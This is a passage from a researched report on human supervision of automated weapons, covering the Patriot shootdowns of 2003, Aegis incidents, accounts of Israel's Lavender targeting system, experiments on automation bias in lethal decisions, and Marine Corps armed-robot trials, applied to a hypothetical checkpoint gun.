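The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. False tracks had also appeared before the invasion. Riggs saw soldiers in Kuwait watching an apparent ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but the units in Kuwait did not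 receive the warning.

Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks. Crews evidently held fire on nearly all of them, although some may never have threatened anything Patriot was defending. Human checking therefore worked more often than the two shootings suggest.

Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

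Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot fired on aircraft in two of those sorties, or one in 20,500, but those two made up 18 percent of the eleven targets it engaged. As in the worked example, the share of mistaken engagements was high because attackers were rare.

A weapon creates further dangers when people on its own side do not trust it. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar's battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. At a checkpoint, drivers who feared the gun might speed up or turn back, and the software might then treat that as a sign of an attack.

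### Why watching can take more skill than firing

Hawley argues that a more automated weapon needs more skilled operators, not less skilled ones as people often assume. An operator who does the work by hand follows the situation while doing it, but a monitor has little to do for hours and then has to work out what is happening and whether the machine is wrong. The Army general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

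To intervene well, the monitor also has to know how the software produces its classifications and where it tends to fail. Marines monitoring a checkpoint gun would need to know whether it misclassifies a car swerving round a pothole as one turning towards the post. They would need this knowledge most in unusual cases, which the software handles worst. Their own skill at judging cars would fade because the gun was doing it for them.

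Simulators can help crews prepare, but extreme situations are difficult to reproduce. In Kuwait, Riggs heard Raytheon's trainer say that he could not make the Patriot system simulate the false tracks for practice. Crews therefore first encountered them on live equipment, shortly before the war.

According to Hawley, the Army moved in the wrong direction after 1991 by assigning less experienced crews and shortening their training. The Army's own inquiry later criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

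Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and he later helped investigate the shootings. He knows the system unusually well, but he also had a long-standing explanation that the shootings seemed to confirm. His evidence comes from those shootings, operational tests and earlier research on automation. It does not include a comparison of well-trained and poorly trained crews handling the same false track.

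*Machine Failing* argues that more experience would probably not have helped much, because the identification faults left crews with little time or information to overrule the system. It attributes the problem to a development process that did not test how operators coped until the design was nearly finished, a criticism Hawley shares. The battery that held its fire is consistent with both views, since its officers chose to check and had more time to do so. For a checkpoint, this suggests that training and a longer approach road would work best together.

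Hawley would still allow automatic fire, because people approving each shot could not keep up if many ballistic missiles arrived at once. A monitor who distrusts the machine too much can also interfere with it. He would have crews treat the system as fallible and train on hard cases. The Defense Science Board likewise recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software and displays to make it possible.

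Immediately after White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this rule impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before approval can be given. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the rule was not tested. The Army later made less drastic changes, adding checks before firing and teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications.

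### The Navy's Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system closely resembles Patriot. Each can identify targets automatically, recommend them for a person to engage, or fire by itself unless a person stops it. CSET argues that the Army encouraged crews to rely on the machine, while the Navy favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors work to identify each radar track, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and instructed them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer.

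But the same manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct reply. A Navy crew following it might well have fired on the silent Tornado too.

Favouring human judgement did not prevent a far deadlier mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them and took it for a fighter. Unlike the Patriot crews, they went wrong by failing to use accurate information from the machine.

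The way Aegis displayed that information may have contributed. *Machine Failing* reports that the screen did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. An engineer had argued unsuccessfully for adding this to the display. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing, without alerting the crew. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude.

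A checkpoint display could cause similar mistakes. A Marine watching a string of speed readings might not see that a car was braking. If the software swapped the labels on two cars, the Marine could approve a shot at the wrong one.

The comparison does not show which service's approach is safer, because CSET does not measure how often each makes mistakes, and ships and land batteries face different conditions. A month after the study appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but nobody died. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to several factors and describes a crew under stress after an unexpectedly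 early Houthi attack.

### Approving Lavender's targets

Aegis and Patriot crews had minutes at most because something seemed to be coming at them. The Israeli officers who described Lavender were choosing people to bomb at home, usually at night. Abraham, in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call in April 2024, drew on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. By their account, the process ran like this:

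1. The software compares surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known militants.
2. It gives almost every person a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.
3. The army sets a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.
4. An officer reviews each one before authorising a bombing. One source normally took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male.
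5. Another program signals when the person has entered the family home, and the air force bombs it.

The sources said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The people it selected by mistake included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone.

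Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. If a tenth were errors, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The real number could have been higher or lower, because the army moved the threshold and a test at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at another. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings.

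Checking that the target was male could catch few of these errors. It would reveal that a woman was using a militant's old phone, but a policeman with a militant's name would pass. The sources said nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind a rating. Twenty seconds might be enough to spot a mistake in a clear photograph, but not one that is evident only from a file the officer does not open.

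The number of targets helps explain the haste. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 people in about 26 eight-hour days, but at an hour each it would take more than 4,600. One source said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time and that the army accepted the errors. B. defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

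Automation bias, the tendency to believe that a machine is right, explains only part of what these officers described, because they knew that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. Some described approval as a "rubber stamp" and said they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order. Training people to be more sceptical would not solve that problem if their commanders still wanted quick approvals. Researchers can separate trust in a machine from obedience to a commander in laboratory experiments, but not from these interviews.

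### What the Israeli military denies

The military responded in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

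In a longer explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes several human decisions. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. A person's presence in the database cannot be the only basis for an attack.

Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers under pressure treated the required examination as a formality. But the two sides contradict each other on other points, including whether Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants.

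Footage of a 2023 lecture, obtained by Abraham, supports the officers on one point. In it, the head of an Israeli military intelligence AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, then ranks them and applies a threshold. This sounds very like the prediction the military later denied using. However, he did not identify the system as Lavender, and he also said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

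Both sides agree that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about people in Gaza, and that analysts used it in identifying targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and argues that the crucial issue is whether anyone properly vets the machine's suggestions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The 20 seconds, the 10 percent error rate and the 37,000 names all depend on testimony from unnamed officers, but their account is hard to dismiss because they were directly involved and agree on several points.

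### The September 2026 hearing and the Minab school

Witnesses raised the same concern before the US Congress on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Patriot shootings support that warning, but the testimony did not by itself establish how carefully people check AI targets or how often they miss errors.

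The debate has also come to include a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike does not count as a case of hasty approval of an AI's target without evidence that AI selected the school, that a person approved the machine's recommendation, and that someone skipped a check. Old intelligence or an ordinary human mistake can also send a missile to the wrong building.

### How closely these cases resemble a checkpoint

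The Patriot cases are closer to a checkpoint than Lavender is, though each differs from it in important ways:

| | Patriot in 2003 | Lavender, by the officers' account | Armed machine at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About a minute, or only seconds | About 20 seconds, with no attack under way | 1.4 to 4.6 seconds in the worked example |
| What a person has to judge | What the object is | Whether someone belongs to an armed group | What the driver intends |
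| Other evidence | Mostly other radars | Intelligence files that officers did not have to read | The car and the driver's response to warnings |
| Danger in waiting | A missile could hit the battery or the troops it protects | The target might leave the house | A bomb could reach the post |

Like guards at a checkpoint, the Patriot crews believed that something was about to kill them, and nearly everything that came near them was friendly. Unlike the guards, they could not warn an aircraft off and see how it responded. Civilian cars have no transponder to confirm that they are harmless. Identifying the driver would not show whether a car was a threat, since a known local resident could be carrying a bomb and a stranger could be lost.

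The Tornado shootdown is the best argument for building in a delay. A longer look would probably have corrected the computer's mistake, just as an extra second at a checkpoint might show that a driver is braking. But the crew could not know the computer was wrong, and waiting would have been dangerous if it had been right.

Lavender is a poor guide to split-second decisions to shoot, because no approaching car forced the officers to hurry. It would be more relevant if an armed machine at a checkpoint also recognised faces or number plates and flagged people on an intelligence list. The Marine might then see a high rating without knowing what it was based on, and the driver might have borrowed a militant's car or might share his name. But if the driver stops at the barrier, the Marine has time to check.

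## Experiments on how people follow a machine's advice to use force

Experimenters can hold orders, time and information constant and vary only the machine's advice, but this makes the situation less realistic. In the experiments below, nobody's life depended on the participants' answers, and no participant had to judge a driver.

### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and half had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better.

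The researchers counted errors of omission, in which students missed a problem the computer had also missed, separately from errors of commission, in which they followed its wrong recommendation. The students with the computer could have caught its mistakes by checking the flight instruments, just as a Marine can look up from the screen at the car, but evidently many did not. Checking would be harder for the Marine, because flight instruments give a definite reading, while a car may fail to slow down for several reasons.

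### A robot that gave random advice about killing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a graver decision and a much worse adviser. Participants played drone operators for 12 rounds, each of which went like this:

1. Eight grey images flash past, each for about two-thirds of a second. Half carry a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians.
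2. One image reappears without its symbol. The participant decides, with no time limit, whether it had shown enemies or civilians.
3. A robot gives its own answer, which disagrees with the participant's at random in half the rounds.
4. The participant decides again.
5. The participant fires a missile or withdraws.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants the decision was theirs. During the task, participants did not learn whether their answers were right. The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory with a university sample and then online with a larger, more varied group.

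| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about killing changed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Judgements that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 percent of the time. Across all rounds, accuracy in the laboratory therefore fell by about 9 points, half as much as in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

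The rates of changed judgements combine correct and incorrect first answers. If first answers were as accurate in the rounds with a disagreement as they were overall, the laboratory group changed about 53 percent of its correct answers and 72 percent of its wrong ones. The same calculation gives about 70 percent of correct answers for the online group, but this estimate is shaky because it also implies that the group changed its wrong answers less readily than its correct ones, and the researchers' analysis found the opposite.

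Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of themselves (their confidence averaged about 55 percent), and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were. They also had little chance of finding out how bad it was. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with the laboratory participants in about four of the 12 rounds. This one disagreed in six, and that difference is hard to notice without feedback.

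If the laboratory participants had been as willing to switch for a robot that was right 90 percent of the time, their accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 86 percent. The experiment shows how readily people defer to a machine when they do not know how accurate it is. Whether this does harm depends on the machine's accuracy, and it would do harm at a checkpoint where about 99 flags in 100 are false.

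Neither the robot's agreement nor its disagreement was informative, but participants' confidence rose by about 16 points when it agreed and fell by 8 or 9 points when it disagreed and they kept their initial judgment. Those who kept their judgment had started out more confident, at about 66 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who changed it. A Marine who is unsure about a car would probably be the most easily swayed, and would feel more certain if the machine's advice happened to match their own judgment.

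When the machine disagreed with them, people were less likely to abandon a judgement that the target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation.

Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure projected on a screen. In the online experiment, participants changed their answer in 67.9 percent of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, 68.9 percent when the machine talked but had no human shape, and 65.1 percent when it showed its answer in a text box. A gun's display would probably look most like the text box, so a plain design would not remove much of the deference.

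The main difference from a checkpoint is that a Marine can keep watching the car, while these participants had only their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. They were also not soldiers, and the researchers accept that the task was not particularly stressful. A frightened guard might defer more to the machine, or might fire before it had given any advice.

### Why a little knowledge may be worse than none

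Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether people who know more about AI defer to it less. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from features such as wing and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it.

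In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. The much higher rates in the drone experiment exclude such rounds. When they are included, the laboratory participants in that experiment changed their answers about 30 percent of the time.

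The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining three things: how much they had heard about it, how much they had used it or written code, and how they did on two quiz questions. After adjusting for age, education and other factors, they estimated how often people would change their answer on an AI's advice:

| | Lowest score | Peak, in between | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
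| Having heard about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from the quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of using AI or coding | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it. Those who know a little have heard what it can do but not how it fails, and feel able to judge when to rely on it. Those who know a lot have also learned about its failures, so they check more. The peak is highest for having heard about AI, which fits this explanation, since people can hear a great deal about a technology without seeing it make a mistake.

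The evidence for the curve is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The advice was often right, so participants who changed their answers were not necessarily making a mistake. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, which leaves little data at the top of the scale. Above all, the researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, rather than teaching some of them about it. They ran the survey in 2022, and far more people use AI now, so the group with a little knowledge has probably changed.

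Still, the result suggests that short courses carry a risk. A one-hour briefing on what the gun can do might move a Marine from the wary group to the one that defers most. A briefing on how the gun fails would be less likely to do so.

People who were better at the task also relied less on advice. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer on an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Marines whose skill at judging cars had faded might therefore rely more on the gun's software.

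### Cadets who followed less bad advice

Few experiments on this subject have used military participants. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to tell whether the AI was wrong.

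Across all rounds, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to think it had many benefits. But slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

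Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. The difference remained after adjusting for these scores, but a few practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The researchers also surveyed the cadets three years after the public, and the public sample came from nine countries. The main differences from a Marine checkpoint are that the cadets were students, faced no approaching car, and may have had little or no experience guarding a post.

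So far, working with a machine for longer has not stopped people from being influenced by its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in command-and-control exercises. The cadets then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war, with five options ranging from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

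Forty-nine percent of the cadets advised by the robot shifted their answer, as did 48 percent of those advised by the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had shifted shifted again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer.

The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so cadets who shifted their answers were not necessarily making a mistake. Unlike Marines at a checkpoint, they also had time to think and were weighing millions of hypothetical deaths. But the human adviser was as persuasive as the robot, and that finding does apply to checkpoints. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a willingness to listen to a teammate, and a Marine might defer to another Marine who shouted that the car was a bomb as easily as to a machine.

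A machine's bias toward or against attacking can also affect people's decisions. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, participants decided whether to attack enemies when doing so risked collateral damage. They made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI was involved. Commanders who set a checkpoint gun to flag cars early could therefore also make the Marine beside it more willing to shoot.

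### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. A Marine who dismisses a correct warning keeps the gun from stopping a bomber who is driving up to the post, either by withholding approval to fire (in the loop) or by vetoing the shot (on the loop).

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which would make this error far more common than following wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they count 516 rounds for the cadets. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, they would have had about 519 rounds with AI advice in total, including those in which the AI agreed with them. The count therefore seems to include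 rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already correct, so there was no advice to reject.

The researchers also acknowledge that someone who sticks to a first answer may be confident in it without distrusting the AI. The firmer finding is that the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public but showed no sign of making better use of correct advice.

How much under-trust matters depends on how often the machine is right. In the aircraft experiments, about half the advice was correct, so ignoring it all would have lost much useful information. In the worked example, only about one flagged car in 100 carries a bomb, so a Marine who doubted every flag would nearly always be right, but a single missed bomb could kill everyone at the post. A low rate of wrong rejections across all flags would therefore not show that the Marine could be relied on to act when a car did carry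 a bomb.

### Approving compared with vetoing

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of supervision comes from a task without weapons. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had 41 people each supervise four simulated drones that were looking for soldiers along possible convoy routes. Everyone did a five-minute mission under each of four arrangements:

- **Manual:** the drones found soldiers, and the participant marked them as friendly, neutral or enemy.
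- **Advice:** the drones also suggested a label.
- **Consent:** the drones selected a label, and the participant had to confirm or change it.
- **Veto:** the drones selected and confirmed the label, and the participant could review and change it.

In each mission with labels, 22 of the drones' 24 labels were right (about 92 percent), and the drones flew past two targets without reporting them.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
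|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose an unsafe route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were almost equal in overall accuracy, and both took less work than the manual and advice arrangements. But participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest missed targets under veto. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people became complacent when the drones needed no input from them.

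The overall score reflects little of this difference because only two of the 24 labels were wrong, so a person who corrected neither would lose just 8 percentage points. At a checkpoint, each of those errors could endanger a family. The numbers are small, and the researchers reported no statistical test of the difference in uncorrected labels.

Participants in this experiment could also correct a label at any time during the mission after the drones had applied it, whereas a veto over a gun has to come before the gun fires at the driver. The comparison therefore probably understates how much worse a timed veto would be at catching mistakes.

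No known public experiment has compared approval with a timed veto in a task where people decide whether to kill. The closest in subject is *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2024), which studied how autonomous systems affect people's moral decisions and their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens.

A direct test could adapt the design of *The impact of time constraints on moral decision making*, in which military participants acted as drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI. The shorter limit is close to the 4.6 seconds that the Marine in the worked example has when a car approaches at 50 km/h. One group could approve each attack and a second could veto it, with a machine that sometimes selected civilians. A third group with no machine, as in the shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments of the Australian Army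 Research Centre, would show how well people do alone. The test would measure how often people miss an alert or respond too late, which are the cases in the worked example where the choice between approval and veto determines whether the gun fires.

### Which remedies have evidence and fit the time available

Researchers and engineers have proposed many ways to make people check a machine's advice. Some of them won't work at a checkpoint because the car keeps moving while the person checks.

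| Remedy | Evidence that people decide better | Time it takes as a car approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Showing how confident the machine is | People respond to it, but perhaps not more accurately | Almost none |
| Asking for the human's judgement first | Weak: many people still changed their minds | A second or more |
| Forcing a delay | Some, from a task about planning meals | The whole delay |
| Planting false alarms | None known for decisions to use force | None, if done between cars |
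| Training on the machine's failures | Fewer errors of commission, but no fewer of omission | None |
| Rotating watches | None known for decisions to use force | None |

West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the young people in the comparison group hardly responded to the description. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. The result shows that a label can change how much people trust a machine, which is useful only if the label is accurate.

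The description also applied to the adviser in general, not to a particular aircraft. A checkpoint gun's display might instead give a figure for each car. "About 1 in 100 cars flagged like this is an attacker" would mislead a Marine less than "99 percent accurate", but calculating the first figure would require good records of earlier flags.

Asking people to answer before they see the machine's advice is meant to stop the advice from shaping their answer. The drone and aircraft experiments both did this, and participants still gave up many correct answers. None of the experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so the step may have helped somewhat. A Marine could answer first by pressing "threat" or "no threat" while the machine was still classifying the car, and the display could then show whether the Marine and the machine agreed. With a car approaching at 80 km/h, even that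 would use up much of the available time.

A forced delay makes people think before they can accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing it for decisions about killing, and cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. At a checkpoint, a three-second delay would leave the Marine 1.6 seconds if a car approached at 50 km/h, and would be longer than the time available at 80 km/h. With a human on the loop, the delay would also have to apply to the gun. Otherwise, it would only stop the Marine from vetoing.

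Time to think may not be enough by itself. Participants in the drone experiment could take as long as they liked over their first answer, and many still abandoned it. A delay would probably help more if it let the Marine see something new, such as whether the car slowed after the warning light.

Planted false alarms would test whether Marines were checking the alerts on the screen. Supervisors could insert a recording of a car into a drill and see whether the Marine approved the shot. They would have to disconnect the gun first, especially with a human on the loop, because it could otherwise fire if the Marine failed the test. At the rates in the worked example, though, Marines would already see about 100 false alarms for each attacker. They would get much less practice with genuine attacks, so drills would need planted attackers too.

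Training has the best evidence of the remedies that take no time at the post. In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the machine did not flag). This may be because a wrong recommendation reminds people of the training, but nothing reminds them when the machine gives no alert. Alberdi et al. (2009) also argue, in a review of research on alerting systems, that training and new procedures do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

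That weakness is less serious at a checkpoint where few unflagged cars are dangerous. Training did reduce the kind of error that includes approving a shot at a harmless car. It is unclear from the crew experiment whether training would also prevent failed vetoes, which have features of both kinds of error.

In the same experiment, crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong directions. A second Marine watching the same screen might therefore do little to prevent these errors.

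Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions may not work either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there. Similarly, after a shooting, a Marine might sincerely report signs of a threat that the cameras did not record.

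In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI made just as many errors after the researchers took it away. They seemed to have learned its faulty rule. Marines might likewise learn a false rule from the gun, such as treating every car that drifts across the lane as a threat, and go on applying it at a post with no machine. Rotating watches should help with fatigue, but it would not correct this mistake if the replacements had trained on the same gun. Somebody would have to tell the Marines afterwards which flagged cars had been harmless.

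## Marines working beside armed robots

The Marine Corps plans for robots that take an order, carry it out and report back, as a junior Marine would. The armed robots it is publicly known to have tested are closer to remote-controlled weapons, because a person decides on every shot. The word "teammate" can refer to either kind, but a Marine at a checkpoint would have a very different job with each.

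### MAARS, a machine gun with a loudspeaker

By 2012, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory was testing the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS), a tracked robot that weighs about 170 kg and carries a medium machine gun. It could obey about 40 voice commands, such as to stop or to aim its turret in a given direction, according to Stars and Stripes' *Smart gun on wheels, robotic mule latest steps in automated warriors* (2012). The operator still fired the gun, but the robot corrected the aim for wind and range. Gunnery Sergeant Steven Sullivan, the project officer, valued the voice commands because the operator no longer had to look down at a controller. He hoped the robot could serve as a scout or sentry because he would rather lose a robot than a Marine.

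Marine Corps Times (2015) reported that MAARS could "stand post" for 12 hours if it mostly used its cameras. In the summer of 2016, Marines from the 3rd Battalion, 5th Marine Regiment tried it at Camp Pendleton in California. According to Marine Corps Times (2016), the laboratory wanted to know whether a robotic gun could give small units more firepower or sentry cover while its operator stayed somewhere safer.

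The U.S. Army's *Robots can stand in for Soldiers during risky missions* describes an exercise that came closer to the checkpoint setting, in which the Army used MAARS in a staged encounter at a traffic control point. Elsewhere in the exercise, a different robot opened a truck's cargo door, read the label on a barrel of explosives through its camera and carried the barrel away. Inspecting cargo by robot would protect checkpoint guards without involving a gun.

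The robot can give most of the warnings a guard would. QinetiQ's data sheet, *MAARS* (2021), lists the operator's voice over a loudspeaker, recorded messages, a siren, dazzling lasers, and sponge and tear gas grenades, then explosive grenades and the machine gun. The robot can work more than a kilometre from its operator, so Marines could place it well up the road. If it stood 100 metres beyond the post's warning light, a driver approaching at 80 km/h would get the first warning 4.5 seconds sooner, and the Marine in the worked example would have 5.9 seconds left to judge the car instead of 1.4.

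According to Forces News' *MAARS Mission*, commanders objected to deploying the MAARS robot because they worried that its machine-gun bullets could travel far enough to cause collateral damage. At a checkpoint, cars waiting behind the target might be in the line of fire, even if the operator had judged the target's driver correctly.

Few people in the military seem to have wanted the robot to fire by itself then. After an Army demonstration in October 2013, NDIA, a US defence industry association, published a briefing on armed robots that said "automatic engagement is not desired currently".

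### What UTACC asks of a robot teammate

Colonel James Jenkins, then the Warfighting Laboratory's director of science and technology, said that once shooting starts, a Marine operating a robot by remote control either becomes so absorbed in it that he loses track of his surroundings or "drops the controller and becomes a rifleman". Marine Corps Times reported that the Corps wanted robots that could act on an order without constant attention, as a subordinate team leader does. Jenkins was unsure whether that independence should extend to life-and-death decisions.

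The laboratory sponsored a project on this idea, Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC). Officers did much of the work in master's theses at the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017) studied a four-member fire team, the smallest Marine infantry unit, in which a robot performs all the duties of at least one member. They broke the team's drills for meeting an enemy into small steps and worked out who could do each step and who could help. This was a design exercise on paper, so it shows what such a robot would need but not whether it would work.

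The theses take three requirements from a 2014 dissertation by the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson. Each applies to the Marine as well as the robot.

| Requirement | What it means | At a shared checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Teammates can see one another's status and what each knows | The Marine can see which car the gun is tracking and why; the robot registers that the Marine has waved a car through |
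| Predictability | Teammates act consistently enough for others to plan around them | The Marine knows when the turret will turn towards a car; the robot allows for a Marine stepping into the road |
| Directability | Teammates can direct one another | The Marine can order the gun to hold fire; the robot can warn of a car the Marine has not seen |

When observability fails, drivers are in more danger if the Marine is on the loop than in the loop, because the gun can fire at a car that the Marine does not know it has selected. Predictability would help most in this case. A Marine who knew that the gun classified every car passing the second sign at more than 60 km/h as a threat could start watching a fast car before an alert appeared.

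Wilcox and Chenoweth warn that in a sudden fight the machine will have no time to get help with its decisions or to try again. That is a strong argument for autonomy in an ambush, where the team is already under fire. Marine doctrine tells troops ambushed by an enemy less than 50 metres away to attack at once, without waiting for an order. That drill presupposes an attack, so it is the wrong basis for designing a robot for a checkpoint, where a car 50 metres away may just have bad brakes.

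Fout and Ploski (2018) argue in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication* that the Marine Corps should hold a robot to a set standard, as it does every Marine. For an armed robot at a checkpoint, that standard would have to include not firing on harmless drivers, which a marksmanship test would not measure.

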